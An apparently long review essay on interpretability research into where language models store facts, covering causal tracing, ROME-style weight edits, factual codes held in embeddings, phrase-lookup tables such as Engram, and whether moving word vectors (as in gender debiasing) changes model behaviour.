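In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. Its output helped only when it came from the same fact, and inserting its output for a different fact changed the gap by −0.032. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, and the effect came from the pair of experts the router had selected.

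These experiments extend causal tracing to a newer design, but Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last position of the prompt, where the attribute arrives, and not at the subject, where enrichment would take place. Restoring the Qwen3 expert never made the right answer the model's top choice. The researchers also kept only facts where the noise had a sufficiently large effect, so the results can't show how often damaged embeddings spoil an answer in these models.

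### Enrichment at the subject, recall at the end

Restoring a layer's hidden state also restores what every earlier layer contributed to it. If the answer returns, the experimenter can't tell whether that layer looked up the fact or merely passed it on.

In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) avoided this by replacing weights instead of states, a method they call weight grafting. They first fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as which real actors had appeared together in a made-up film. Then they ran the pretrained model and switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions, so only those positions could contribute the new facts.

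Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Surprisingly, one position was sometimes enough. With the fine-tuned weights at the last token only, the right name was among Gemma's top five tokens in 53% of cases, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. With them at the actor's name only, the figure for GPT-2 XL was 28%.

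A model can add a fact to its representation of the subject as it processes the name, or it can recall the fact at the end, just before the prediction. In the Gemma experiment, the actor's name passed through the original embeddings and layers, so nothing at that position could contain the new fact. An embedding edit could still disrupt such an answer by making the actor unrecognisable, but the actor's embeddings would contain no trace of the new fact to remove.

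Some of the 28% for GPT-2 XL might come from changes to the embeddings, because Nief and colleagues used the fine-tuned embeddings as well as the fine-tuned layers at every position they switched. Switching only the embeddings would separate their effect from that of the layers. The model also learned these new facts during a short fine-tuning, and a model might store facts from its original training differently.

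### Why locating a fact doesn't tell an editor where to change it

If causal tracing shows where a fact is, it seems natural to edit the fact there. ROME's choice of layers followed this reasoning. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), tested it on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact they traced the effect of the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers, such as making the Autonomous University of Madrid be in Sweden. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards, they scored the edit as

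rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

Tracing was a poor guide to where edits work best. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

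ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation in success for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect how badly edits to the last layer work. But the scores are also strong evidence against the original assumption, because ROME works at almost any layer, including those where tracing finds little of the fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest in the variant most like causal tracing, where they added noise to the subject's embeddings and edited the MLP weights to produce the right answer anyway. Even in that variant, always editing an early-to-middle layer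 worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Suppose, for example, that layers 5, 10 and 15 each add 1 to the score of "Spain", and nothing supports "Sweden". Causal tracing would point to those three layers. But if an editor makes layer 7 add 4 to the score of "Sweden", then "Sweden" beats "Spain" by 4 to 3, although layer 7 had nothing to do with the original fact. Causal tracing is used to find states that can restore an existing answer, while an editor needs a place where a change can outweigh that answer, and there may be many such places.

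Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. They found this puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers around damages it badly. It is less puzzling given Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a layer that never contributed to a fact could still add a vector that later layers can use. Another explanation, from Hochman and colleagues, is that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in the processing, wherever the knowledge itself may be.

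For embeddings there is a further difference, between changing the input to a lookup and changing the lookup. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a table that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value Wk, which represents its attributes. To give the subject's key k\* a new value v\*, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C is calculated from keys in ordinary text and is used to limit the effect on other subjects. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk, so a key at right angles to u keeps its old value.

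Now take a layer with only two subjects, where C is the identity matrix. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1). An editor wants to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome but keep it made of iron:

| Change | Paris | Rome | Iron | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Key moved halfway to the Colosseum's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key replaced with the Colosseum's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
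| Key unchanged, W rewritten | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the key can only make the tower more like the Colosseum, so its city and material change together. Rewriting W changes only the tower's city and leaves the Colosseum as it was. An embedding edit works by changing the key, but only indirectly, since several layers may process the embedding before it becomes a key.

A real layer has thousands of key directions, and some may affect one attribute much more than they affect the others. An embedding edit could target such a direction, so the example doesn't rule out precise embedding edits. But it suggests why a successful edit to MLP weights is weak evidence of what an embedding edit could achieve. The weight edit can give the subject a combination of attributes that the layer never produced before, while the embedding edit depends on what the existing weights can do.

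### What large noise can and cannot show

Causal tracing is probably the best-known experiment that changes a model's token embeddings. It alters the model's output by adding noise to them, but this noise is far larger than most edits, so the result doesn't simply refute the claim that such changes do little. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which makes the noise vector roughly three times as long as the embedding. In a high-dimensional space the two vectors are almost at right angles, so their sum points about 72 degrees away from the original embedding.

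When the researchers reduced the noise to one standard deviation, its average effect on the answer became very small, although by the same rough calculation that noise still turns an embedding by about 45 degrees. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* therefore contains evidence on both sides, since the model often kept the right answer after quite a large random change to the subject's embeddings but usually lost it after a change three times as large.

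Even the larger noise doesn't erase the token's identity. A vector 72 degrees from the original has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with it. Because GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 components, the similarity to an unrelated token would rarely exceed 0.1. A nearest-neighbour search could therefore probably still recover "Needle" from the noisy vector. (This ignores position vectors and any direction that all the embeddings share.) The trained layers mostly failed to recover the fact, though, as we would expect if they depend on inputs close to the vectors they were trained on.

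Adding noise to the subject's embeddings can show that a prediction depends on them, but not that they contain the fact. Noise on the name "Space Needle" removes the answer "Seattle" whether the city comes from the embeddings or from an MLP twenty layers later. Only the restored runs help distinguish these two cases.

Damaged inputs may also affect which layers appear to matter. Hochman and colleagues used the states of another real name instead of random noise, then repeated their search without inserting any misleading states. The number of steps hardly changed (5.88 in Llama, compared with 5.91 before), but the second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The amount of processing seems fairly stable for a given model, but where it appears to happen depends partly on the experiment.

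In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They argue that researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives. Causal tracing of known facts is less exposed to this problem, since a random network has learned no facts to trace. But a map of restored probabilities can still be explained in several ways, as the disagreement over Qwen's attention layers shows. For embeddings, a more informative experiment would replace the noise with the edit itself, at several strengths, and then restore states one at a time to find where the edit begins to change the answer.

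## How much factual knowledge can the embeddings themselves hold?

Experiments on fact lookup suggest that large language models retrieve most facts about a subject in the layers after the embeddings. But embeddings can hold facts too. In small transformers trained on random facts, the subjects' embeddings end up containing nearly all of them, and changing an embedding in the right direction changes one fact while mostly leaving the others alone. The embeddings of large language models contain much less factual information, probably in part because most names have no row of their own in the embedding matrix.

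### Embeddings as labels

In the associative account of memory, a subject's embedding is just a label, and the weight matrices store which answer goes with which label. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how much such a memory can hold. They give each subject x a random embedding eₓ of length 1 and each answer a random vector u of length 1. If f(x) is the right answer for x, the matrix

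W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

stores all the pairs at once. Multiplying it by the embedding of a subject y gives

W e_y = u_f(y) + Σ_{x≠y} (eₓ·e_y) u_f(x)

The first term is the right answer and the other terms are interference from other subjects. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so each interfering term is small.

A 768-by-768 matrix could distinguish only 768 subjects if their labels were exactly at right angles. With random labels, the number of pairs a matrix can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of entries, which here is 589,824. Nichani and colleagues similarly prove that a one-layer transformer that answers questions about N subjects and R relations can store all NR facts if the number of weights in either its attention layer or its MLP grows roughly in proportion to NR.

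In this account, the embeddings are random and fixed, so they contain no facts. The stated reason for fixing them is that the whole network uses them, so they can't be rearranged to suit one memory inside it.

### Embeddings that contain the answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, asked what happens if the embeddings can be trained. In their task, each relation pairs N subjects at random with N attributes, and the model has to name the attribute when given a subject and a relation. Because the pairings are random, the model has to memorise every one. All the relations use the same attributes, so the relation alone doesn't narrow down the answer.

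They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question with an embedding dimension of

d = 6R log₂N + 1

and an MLP whose width also grows only as R log N. This is the geometric account, in which a subject's embedding already contains its attributes and the MLP selects the one asked for.

The construction gives each attribute a code of 6 log₂N entries, each either 1 or −1. A subject's embedding is a stack of R such codes, one for each relation. Doubling the number of attributes adds only 6 entries to each code. The dimension can grow this slowly because each extra entry doubles the number of possible codes. With 4,096 attributes, each code has 72 entries, so its dot product with itself is 72, and the codes can be chosen so that no two different ones have a dot product above 54.

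The embedding matrix has a row for every subject, so it still grows with the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of an associative memory. The facts are now stored in the embedding matrix instead of the attention and MLP weights.

Here is a small example with two relations and three buildings:

| Building | City | Material |
|---|---|---|
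| Eiffel Tower | Paris (1, 1) | iron (1, −1) |
| Colosseum | Rome (1, −1) | stone (−1, −1) |
| Taj Mahal | Agra (−1, 1) | marble (−1, 1) |

The Eiffel Tower's embedding is (1, 1, 1, −1, 0), with the last entry left free for the relation. The embedding for "city" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the one for "material" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). If someone asks for the tower's material, attention adds the two vectors and passes (1, 1, 1, −1, 2) to the MLP.

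For relation j, the MLP gives block ℓ a penalty p = 2|j − ℓ| and replaces each entry v in that block with

ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The material block has a penalty of 0, and the formula returns its entries unchanged. The city block has a penalty of 2, which makes both terms zero whether v is 1 or −1. Only (1, −1) is left, the code for iron. The MLP itself contains nothing about buildings and would work just as well with any other facts written in the same codes.

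### What each account predicts for an edit

In the geometric example, the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome but keeps it made of iron adds δ = (0, −2, 0, 0, 0) to the tower's embedding. This changes the city block to (1, −1), the code for Rome. The material block stays the same, and so do the other buildings' embeddings, which are in separate rows.

In the associative account, each relation has its own matrix W, but all the matrices read the same labels. The tower's embedding therefore acts like the key that ROME's MLP layer reads, and moving it towards the Colosseum's changes the tower's city and material together. An edit at right angles to every label changes nothing. (In a memory with many more subjects than dimensions, an optimiser might still find a way to change one attribute alone by exploiting small overlaps between the labels.)

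Many common experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts. Under either account, a little random noise should do little harm, and swapping two subjects' embedding rows exchanges all their facts. The test that can distinguish them is to make an edit intended to change a single attribute, then ask the model about the subject's other attributes.

### What the trained models learned

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on one-layer models they had trained on 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations. The models learned every fact once the embeddings had 128 or more components. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, as in the associative account, the models needed at least 512 components to learn 16 relations.

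Another experiment used 8 relations and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. The embedding dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, or to the square root of that number if the MLP became wider along with the embeddings.

The formula from the proof would require 1,153 components for 16 relations, so the trained models pack their attributes much more tightly. With 128 components, separate blocks would have only 8 entries each, and 8 entries of 1 or −1 can distinguish only 256 attributes. The trained embeddings are instead approximately a superposition,

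e ≈ M₁a₁ + M₂a₂ + … + M_R a_R

where aᵣ is the vector of the subject's attribute for relation r, and the matrix Mᵣ places it along the directions that the relation uses. These directions can overlap. The researchers fitted one linear map per relation to recover the attribute from the embedding, and it worked almost perfectly on subjects left out of the fitting. Since the facts were random, the map couldn't have guessed them from other subjects. With frozen embeddings, the same procedure did no better than chance.

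To edit a fact, the researchers calculated the smallest change to the subject's vector that would make the map for one relation return a different attribute. If the embeddings were large enough to hold all the facts, the model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the other relations. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several versions of each edit and reported the best. The plotted results come from editing the hidden state just after attention. This is close to editing the embedding, because attention in these models only averages the subject and relation vectors. The models used RMSNorm, which evidently didn't prevent the edits from working.

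The most ambitious test replaced all the facts at once with new random pairings. It used new subject embeddings, thousands of rows calculated to encode those pairings, and left the rest of the trained network frozen. The models answered many of the new questions correctly without further training. The edit would have failed if the MLP had stored the old facts. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same method did little better than chance.

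When the embeddings were too small, the models often answered with the same subject's attribute for a different relation. With 48 components and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were of this kind, compared with 39% in models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy. If an embedding holds too many facts for its size, most side effects of editing it might therefore be on other facts about the same subject. The usual locality tests would miss these because they check facts about other subjects.

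Questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder to store this way. With R relations, an embedding would need to hold R² answers to cover every two-step question, or 256 answers for 16 relations. It would also be awkward to edit, because changing the wife would leave the old mother-in-law in place. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the model doesn't need to store two-step answers if it writes out the intermediate answer. It then looks up the wife's embedding for the next step, so an edited fact should carry through to the final answer.

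### Facts stored as positions

Real-world facts are connected to each other, unlike random pairings. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained transformers to memorise a network of up to 50,000 points, arranged as many separate paths leading out from one centre. The training data included every link between neighbouring points. For some of the paths, the model also learned to name the first point when given the last one.

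The models could then do this with up to 100% accuracy for paths whose links they had seen only individually. If the links were stored as a lookup table, a model would have to chain up to ten lookups before producing its first token, which is very hard to learn from the final answer alone. The embeddings offered a shortcut, because points on the same path had similar vectors even if they had never appeared together in training. Much of this structure developed even when the models trained only on the links.

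It is puzzling that the embeddings develop this geometry. The same kinds of network could memorise smaller sets of links with their embeddings frozen, so they didn't need the geometry. On tiny graphs, an associative memory formed after two training steps, while the geometric one took about a hundred. The geometry wasn't a more compact way to store the links either.

In its simplest form, this kind of memory scores a pair of points by the dot product of their embeddings. Adding δ to one embedding changes its score with every other point v by δ·e_v. Moving the Eiffel Tower next to Rome would also bring it closer to everything embedded near Rome. Some of these changes might be welcome, since a tower in Rome should be near the Colosseum, but the editor can't choose which relationships change. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that such dependencies limit knowledge editing, though they didn't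 test this. Facts stored in the embeddings may therefore still be hard to edit one at a time.

### What a language model's embeddings reveal

The embedding matrices of real language models do contain information about meaning. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorted the token embeddings of RoBERTa-base into clusters and found a wide range of semantic information in them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much they reveal about particular places and people. He fitted linear maps to predict the coordinates of places and the year in which historical figures died, then tested them on thousands of names left out of the fitting. An R² of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

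| Vectors used | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden state at layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Llama's embeddings predicted where places are and when people lived about as well as GloVe, an older set of word vectors calculated from which words occur together. They mostly indicate roughly which country a place is in or which century a person lived in. Within a country, predictions from the averaged Llama embeddings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true latitude. A correlation that small could come from the words in place names, without any stored knowledge of the particular place.

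Ravfogel and colleagues looked for facts in five language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear maps from the subject's vector to the answer's vector in the unembedding matrix, and scored each prediction by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second). For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 before the first layer and 0.69 at the best layer. For facts about buildings in Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.31 to 0.55. The attributes for people included gender, religion and country of birth, which a name often suggests, so the score of 0.44 doesn't mean that the embeddings held nearly half of the facts about each person.

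### Readable information and used information

A linear map can find information in an embedding that the model doesn't use or could also get from somewhere else. In a LessWrong post about spelling in GPT-J, MW and JB compared what can be read from a token's embedding with what the model does after an edit. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier to recognise tokens that start with it, which gave one direction per letter. Choosing the letter whose direction was closest to the embedding gave the right first letter for about 98.7% of tokens, while GPT-J was right for about 96.7% when prompted for the first letter.

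They then removed the direction for the correct letter from each embedding in a sample of more than 1,000 tokens. GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of them. A stronger edit reversed that component instead of removing it:

e′ = e − 2(e·w)w

where w is the letter's direction, scaled to length 1. After this edit, choosing the closest direction gave the wrong letter for 97.5% of all tokens, but GPT-J was wrong for only 25.2% of its sample. Someone who looked only at the classifiers would have concluded that the edit had almost completely erased the information.

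GPT-J does seem to use the direction, since 91% of its errors after the reversal were other letters in the same token, most often the second. But it must also get the first letter from other parts of the embedding. Spelling is simpler knowledge than where a building stands, and the same problem could easily arise with facts. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether models use the attributes, but only in the small models. For the large models, they showed only that the attributes are readable.

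The first layer appears to use some of the information in the embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) combines GPT-2's embeddings with its first-layer attention weights to calculate how strongly each token's embedding draws attention to every other token, without running the model on any text. For "Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens in one attention head were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". This knowledge helps to assemble a name, and editing the embedding for "Jackson" could disrupt it without changing any fact about a particular Jackson.

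### Names without a row of their own

Every subject in the one-layer models is a single token, but most subjects in a language model span several tokens. Barenholtz also examined Pythia-2.8B, whose tokenizer splits 97% of the names in his data into several tokens, so most of these names share embedding rows with other names.

A vector of ordinary size could hold a good deal about a subject if it represented only that subject. Barenholtz tested vectors with only 300 components that other researchers had trained for whole Wikipedia articles. For the places and people with such vectors, R² was 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama's hidden states gave similar results for the same people and better results for places. The comparison slightly favours the article vectors because both they and the names come from Wikipedia.

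Ravfogel and colleagues found further evidence that tokenization matters when they trained a one-layer model on sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. With a separate token for each word, a linear map recovered the right answer from the embeddings 71% of the time. In a similar experiment with one token for each complete name, this rose to over 97%. These models were trained on little besides the facts, so a large model with the same tokenizer might not arrange its embeddings this way.

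Some recent models give short phrases their own vectors. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, an extra table that the model looks up using the last few tokens, so that "Eiffel Tower" can have its own entry. With the table switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Engram is used alongside the ordinary embedding matrix, and its vectors enter at later layers, such as blocks 2 and 15 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

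In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar table, by changing only these phrase vectors. They first searched for a change at the end of the subject's name that made the model give the new answer across several wordings of the question. They then divided this change among the entries that those wordings used, making smaller changes to entries that many other texts also use. After 2,000 edits, the method succeeded on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases. The score on unrelated questions fell only from 86.8 to 85.2.

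Simply fine-tuning the entries used at the subject's last token in the original prompts worked almost as well on those prompts (99.0%), but it worked on only 59.1% of the paraphrases. The entries depend on the exact words, so "of the Eiffel Tower" and "the famous Eiffel Tower" may use different ones. Sharing entries between facts also caused problems. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved an entry that the edits had changed.

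Cai and colleagues changed individual facts in a large trained model by editing only its lookup vectors, leaving all its attention and MLP weights as they were. These vectors represented phrases and were not the rows of an ordinary embedding matrix. Cai and colleagues also don't establish that the phrase vectors contained the old facts, since the later layers might simply respond usefully to the new vectors.

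## Does moving word vectors closer together or further apart change behaviour?

Cai and colleagues chose their edits by checking the model's answers. Many other edits instead move two words' vectors closer together in the hope that the model will treat the words more similarly, or further apart in the hope that it will treat them more differently. This sometimes works, but the distance between two embeddings is a poor predictor of when it will. The effect depends on how strongly the later layers respond to the direction of the move, which may have little to do with how much the distance changes.

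### Similarity and sensitivity

Suppose embeddings have two components, and the rest of the model computes a score by multiplying the first by 10 and the second by 0.01 and adding the results. A positive score makes the model continue with "he" and a negative one with "she". The embedding for "doctor" is (0.1, 1), which gives a score of 1.01. An editor tries two changes to "nurse":

| Embedding for "nurse" | Cosine similarity to "doctor" | Score |
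|---|---|---|
| Original: (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Second component reversed: (−0.1, −1) | −1.00 | −1.01 |
| First component reversed: (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The first edit makes the two words as dissimilar as they can be, and the score barely changes. The second edit moves the vector only a tenth as far and raises the similarity by just 0.02, but switches the model from "she" to "he". All the vectors have the same length, so RMSNorm would not alter the comparison.

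In general, a change in similarity doesn't determine the change in the scores, because similarity depends on where the other token's embedding lies and the scores depend on the trained weights. Similarity is enough to predict the effect only when the two embeddings become identical, because the layers then receive the same input for either token.

An unedited model often treats words with similar embeddings similarly, because training tends to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. But moving the vectors closer together or further apart afterwards does not repeat the training that produced this link.

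Almost every direction has some effect on the model. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. To have no effect on that layer, a direction would need a dot product of exactly zero with all 3,072 sets of weights. It would also need to have no effect on the attention layers, the other MLP layers and the unembedding matrix. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, except for the one direction that layer normalisation removes. So it makes more sense to ask how sensitive the model is to a direction than whether it uses the direction.

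Cosine similarity can even be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommendation models, which score an item for a user by the dot product of their vectors. For example, the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and their scores for the user (2, 3) are 5 and −1. Dividing the items' second component by 10 and multiplying the user's by 10 leaves both scores unchanged but raises the items' similarity to 0.98.

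Steck and colleagues showed that such rescaling is always possible under one common training objective. In a special case, it can make every pair of different items completely dissimilar without changing any prediction. Another objective, which penalises the size of each table separately, determines the scaling. Normalisation limits such rescaling in transformers, but the researchers expect similar problems in deep models.

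Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of 768 components contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five components dominated this similarity. When the researchers set single components to zero, those components were not the ones whose removal changed the predictions most.

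This warning applies more to hidden states than to embeddings. The behavioural test covered only the last four layers, and in the embedding layers of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, removing the top component left the pattern of similarities almost unchanged (r² = 0.999). Cosine similarity between token embeddings therefore reflects most of the vector, but it weights components only by their size, and later layers may weight them differently.

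### Removing gender from word vectors

The longest-studied attempt to change behaviour by moving word vectors is the removal of gender bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* used 300-component word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The researchers calculated the difference between the vectors in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and extracted the main direction g that the differences shared. They then edited the vectors in two steps.

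The first step, neutralising, removes the gender direction from words that should be neutral and restores their length to 1.

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If ν is the average of the two vectors with its gender component removed, their new vectors are

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

The pair now differs only along g. A neutralised word such as "babysit" has no component in that direction, so it is equally close to both words in the pair.

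The edit worked well by the measures the researchers chose. They generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten people to judge each one. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and 6% afterwards. The vectors' scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed. But these tests examined only the vectors themselves, not any application that used them.

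Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias could still be recovered from the edited vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original bias of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3% before the edit. The classifier was more accurate (96.5%) on vectors from a different method, which tried to concentrate gender in one component during training.

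The edit could not have changed much else. In the 2016 data, the absolute cosine similarity between an occupation and the gender direction averaged only 0.08. Removing a component that small turns a vector by less than 5 degrees and changes the dot product of two such vectors by 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Even with components of 0.3, the dot product would change by only 0.09. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

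Gonen and Goldberg worried that a system trained on the edited vectors, such as one that screens job applications, could learn from these remaining associations. That risk is greatest when training comes after the edit. The layers of a language model edited after training can't learn to use a different cue in response, although they may already use several.

### Bias in vectors and bias in applications

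By 2020, many papers reported progress in terms of a score called WEAT, which measures associations between groups of words. For a word t and two groups A and B, such as male and female words, it starts from

s(t) = average cosine similarity of t to A − average cosine similarity of t to B

The Word Embedding Association Test measures how much closer a word's vector is to one group of words, such as male names, than to another, such as female names. It then compares this measure for two sets of words, such as career and family terms, to produce a bias score. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether this score predicts how an application behaves.

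They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and used two methods to make them either less or more biased. One method changed the balance of sentences in the training text. The other, Attract-Repel, edited the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". They preferred Attract-Repel to removing a gender direction because it changes which words are neighbours. For each version of the vectors, they trained a new model on the frozen vectors, either to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. None of these models was a transformer.

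Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in all conditions. The clearest positive correlation was moderate and appeared for pronouns with word2vec but not with fastText. Some conditions gave negative correlations, and most gave none. Because the applications were trained on the edited vectors, layers adapted to the old vectors can't explain the failure. The applications may have learned the bias from leftover cues or from their own training text.

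A mismatch in the tests explains part of the result. WEAT used words for subjects such as mathematics and art, while the pronoun test was about occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the application's own test data, using them both to modify the vectors and to measure their bias. The table gives the rank correlations between WEAT and gender bias in the applications, over both kinds of vector:

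| Application | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Finding whom a pronoun refers to | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

So moving vectors can change behaviour quite predictably when the task depends directly on the relation between the words that moved, such as linking "he" to "physician". Whether a tweet is hateful depends much more on the context, which Katô and Miyao suggest as a reason for the weak correlations there. Even for pronouns, when WEAT was zero, the application still scored about 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on sentences that fitted the stereotype than on those that reversed it.

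Measurements on language models similarly depend on the test data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of model bias that had correlated strongly with bias in an application. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers took the internal measurement on a different dataset from the application test. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes the same problem in more recent research, where a model's bias score can change while its behaviour on a task stays the same.

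### The same edit in a transformer

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing an embedding edit in a transformer. They gave models more than two million pairs of sentences, such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The right answer was always "neither". A non-transformer model using GloVe vectors answered correctly for 39.4% of the pairs. After they removed the he–she direction from every vector and retrained the model, this rose to 51.9%. Removing a random direction instead gave 40.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

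Dev and colleagues reduced gender bias in BERT's inferences by removing the he–she direction from its token embeddings. Removing a gender direction from BERT's full hidden representations did not reduce the bias, and the embedding edit did not extend to nationality or religion. After editing the embeddings, they also fine-tuned BERT for three passes through the training data, so its layers could have adapted to the change. The results therefore show that changing the geometry of a transformer's embedding matrix can affect its behaviour, but not how much of the effect would have appeared without fine-tuning.

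Replacing one word with another is the opposite extreme from a small shift. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. This amounts to moving the input embedding for "nurse" all the way to that of "man" for one prompt. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite the same research as finding that the embedding layer affected gender bias in generated text more than any other layer did. These results don't show what would happen if the embedding for "nurse" moved only a tenth of the way.

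Some newer work reduces bias by editing a language model's weights instead of adjusting distances between words. *BiasEdit* (2025) trains small networks to modify a small part of a model's parameters. One part of the training objective reduces bias and another preserves the model's ability to predict text. *BiasEdit* removed more bias than older methods with little damage to general abilities, but the tests used sentences with labelled answers, not free text generation.

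### The shape of the whole table

Researchers also summarise the geometry of an entire table in a single number. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and examined their unembedding matrices. Their main measure was effective rank, which is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. If pₖ is the share of the k-th singular value (the strength of the k-th direction) in the total, then

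effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38.

When the researchers changed only the learning rate, effective rank stayed largely stable but the loss varied considerably. However, among models with 28 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. The best models usually had a high effective rank, but so did some poor ones. Average cosine similarity between the vectors predicted performance no more reliably than effective rank did.

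Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that an embedding table's effective rank and average similarity mostly reflect training choices such as batch size and weight decay. They compared separately trained models and did not edit any table, so their results can't show what a given edit would do. But they give little reason to expect that improving either measure by editing the table would improve the model.

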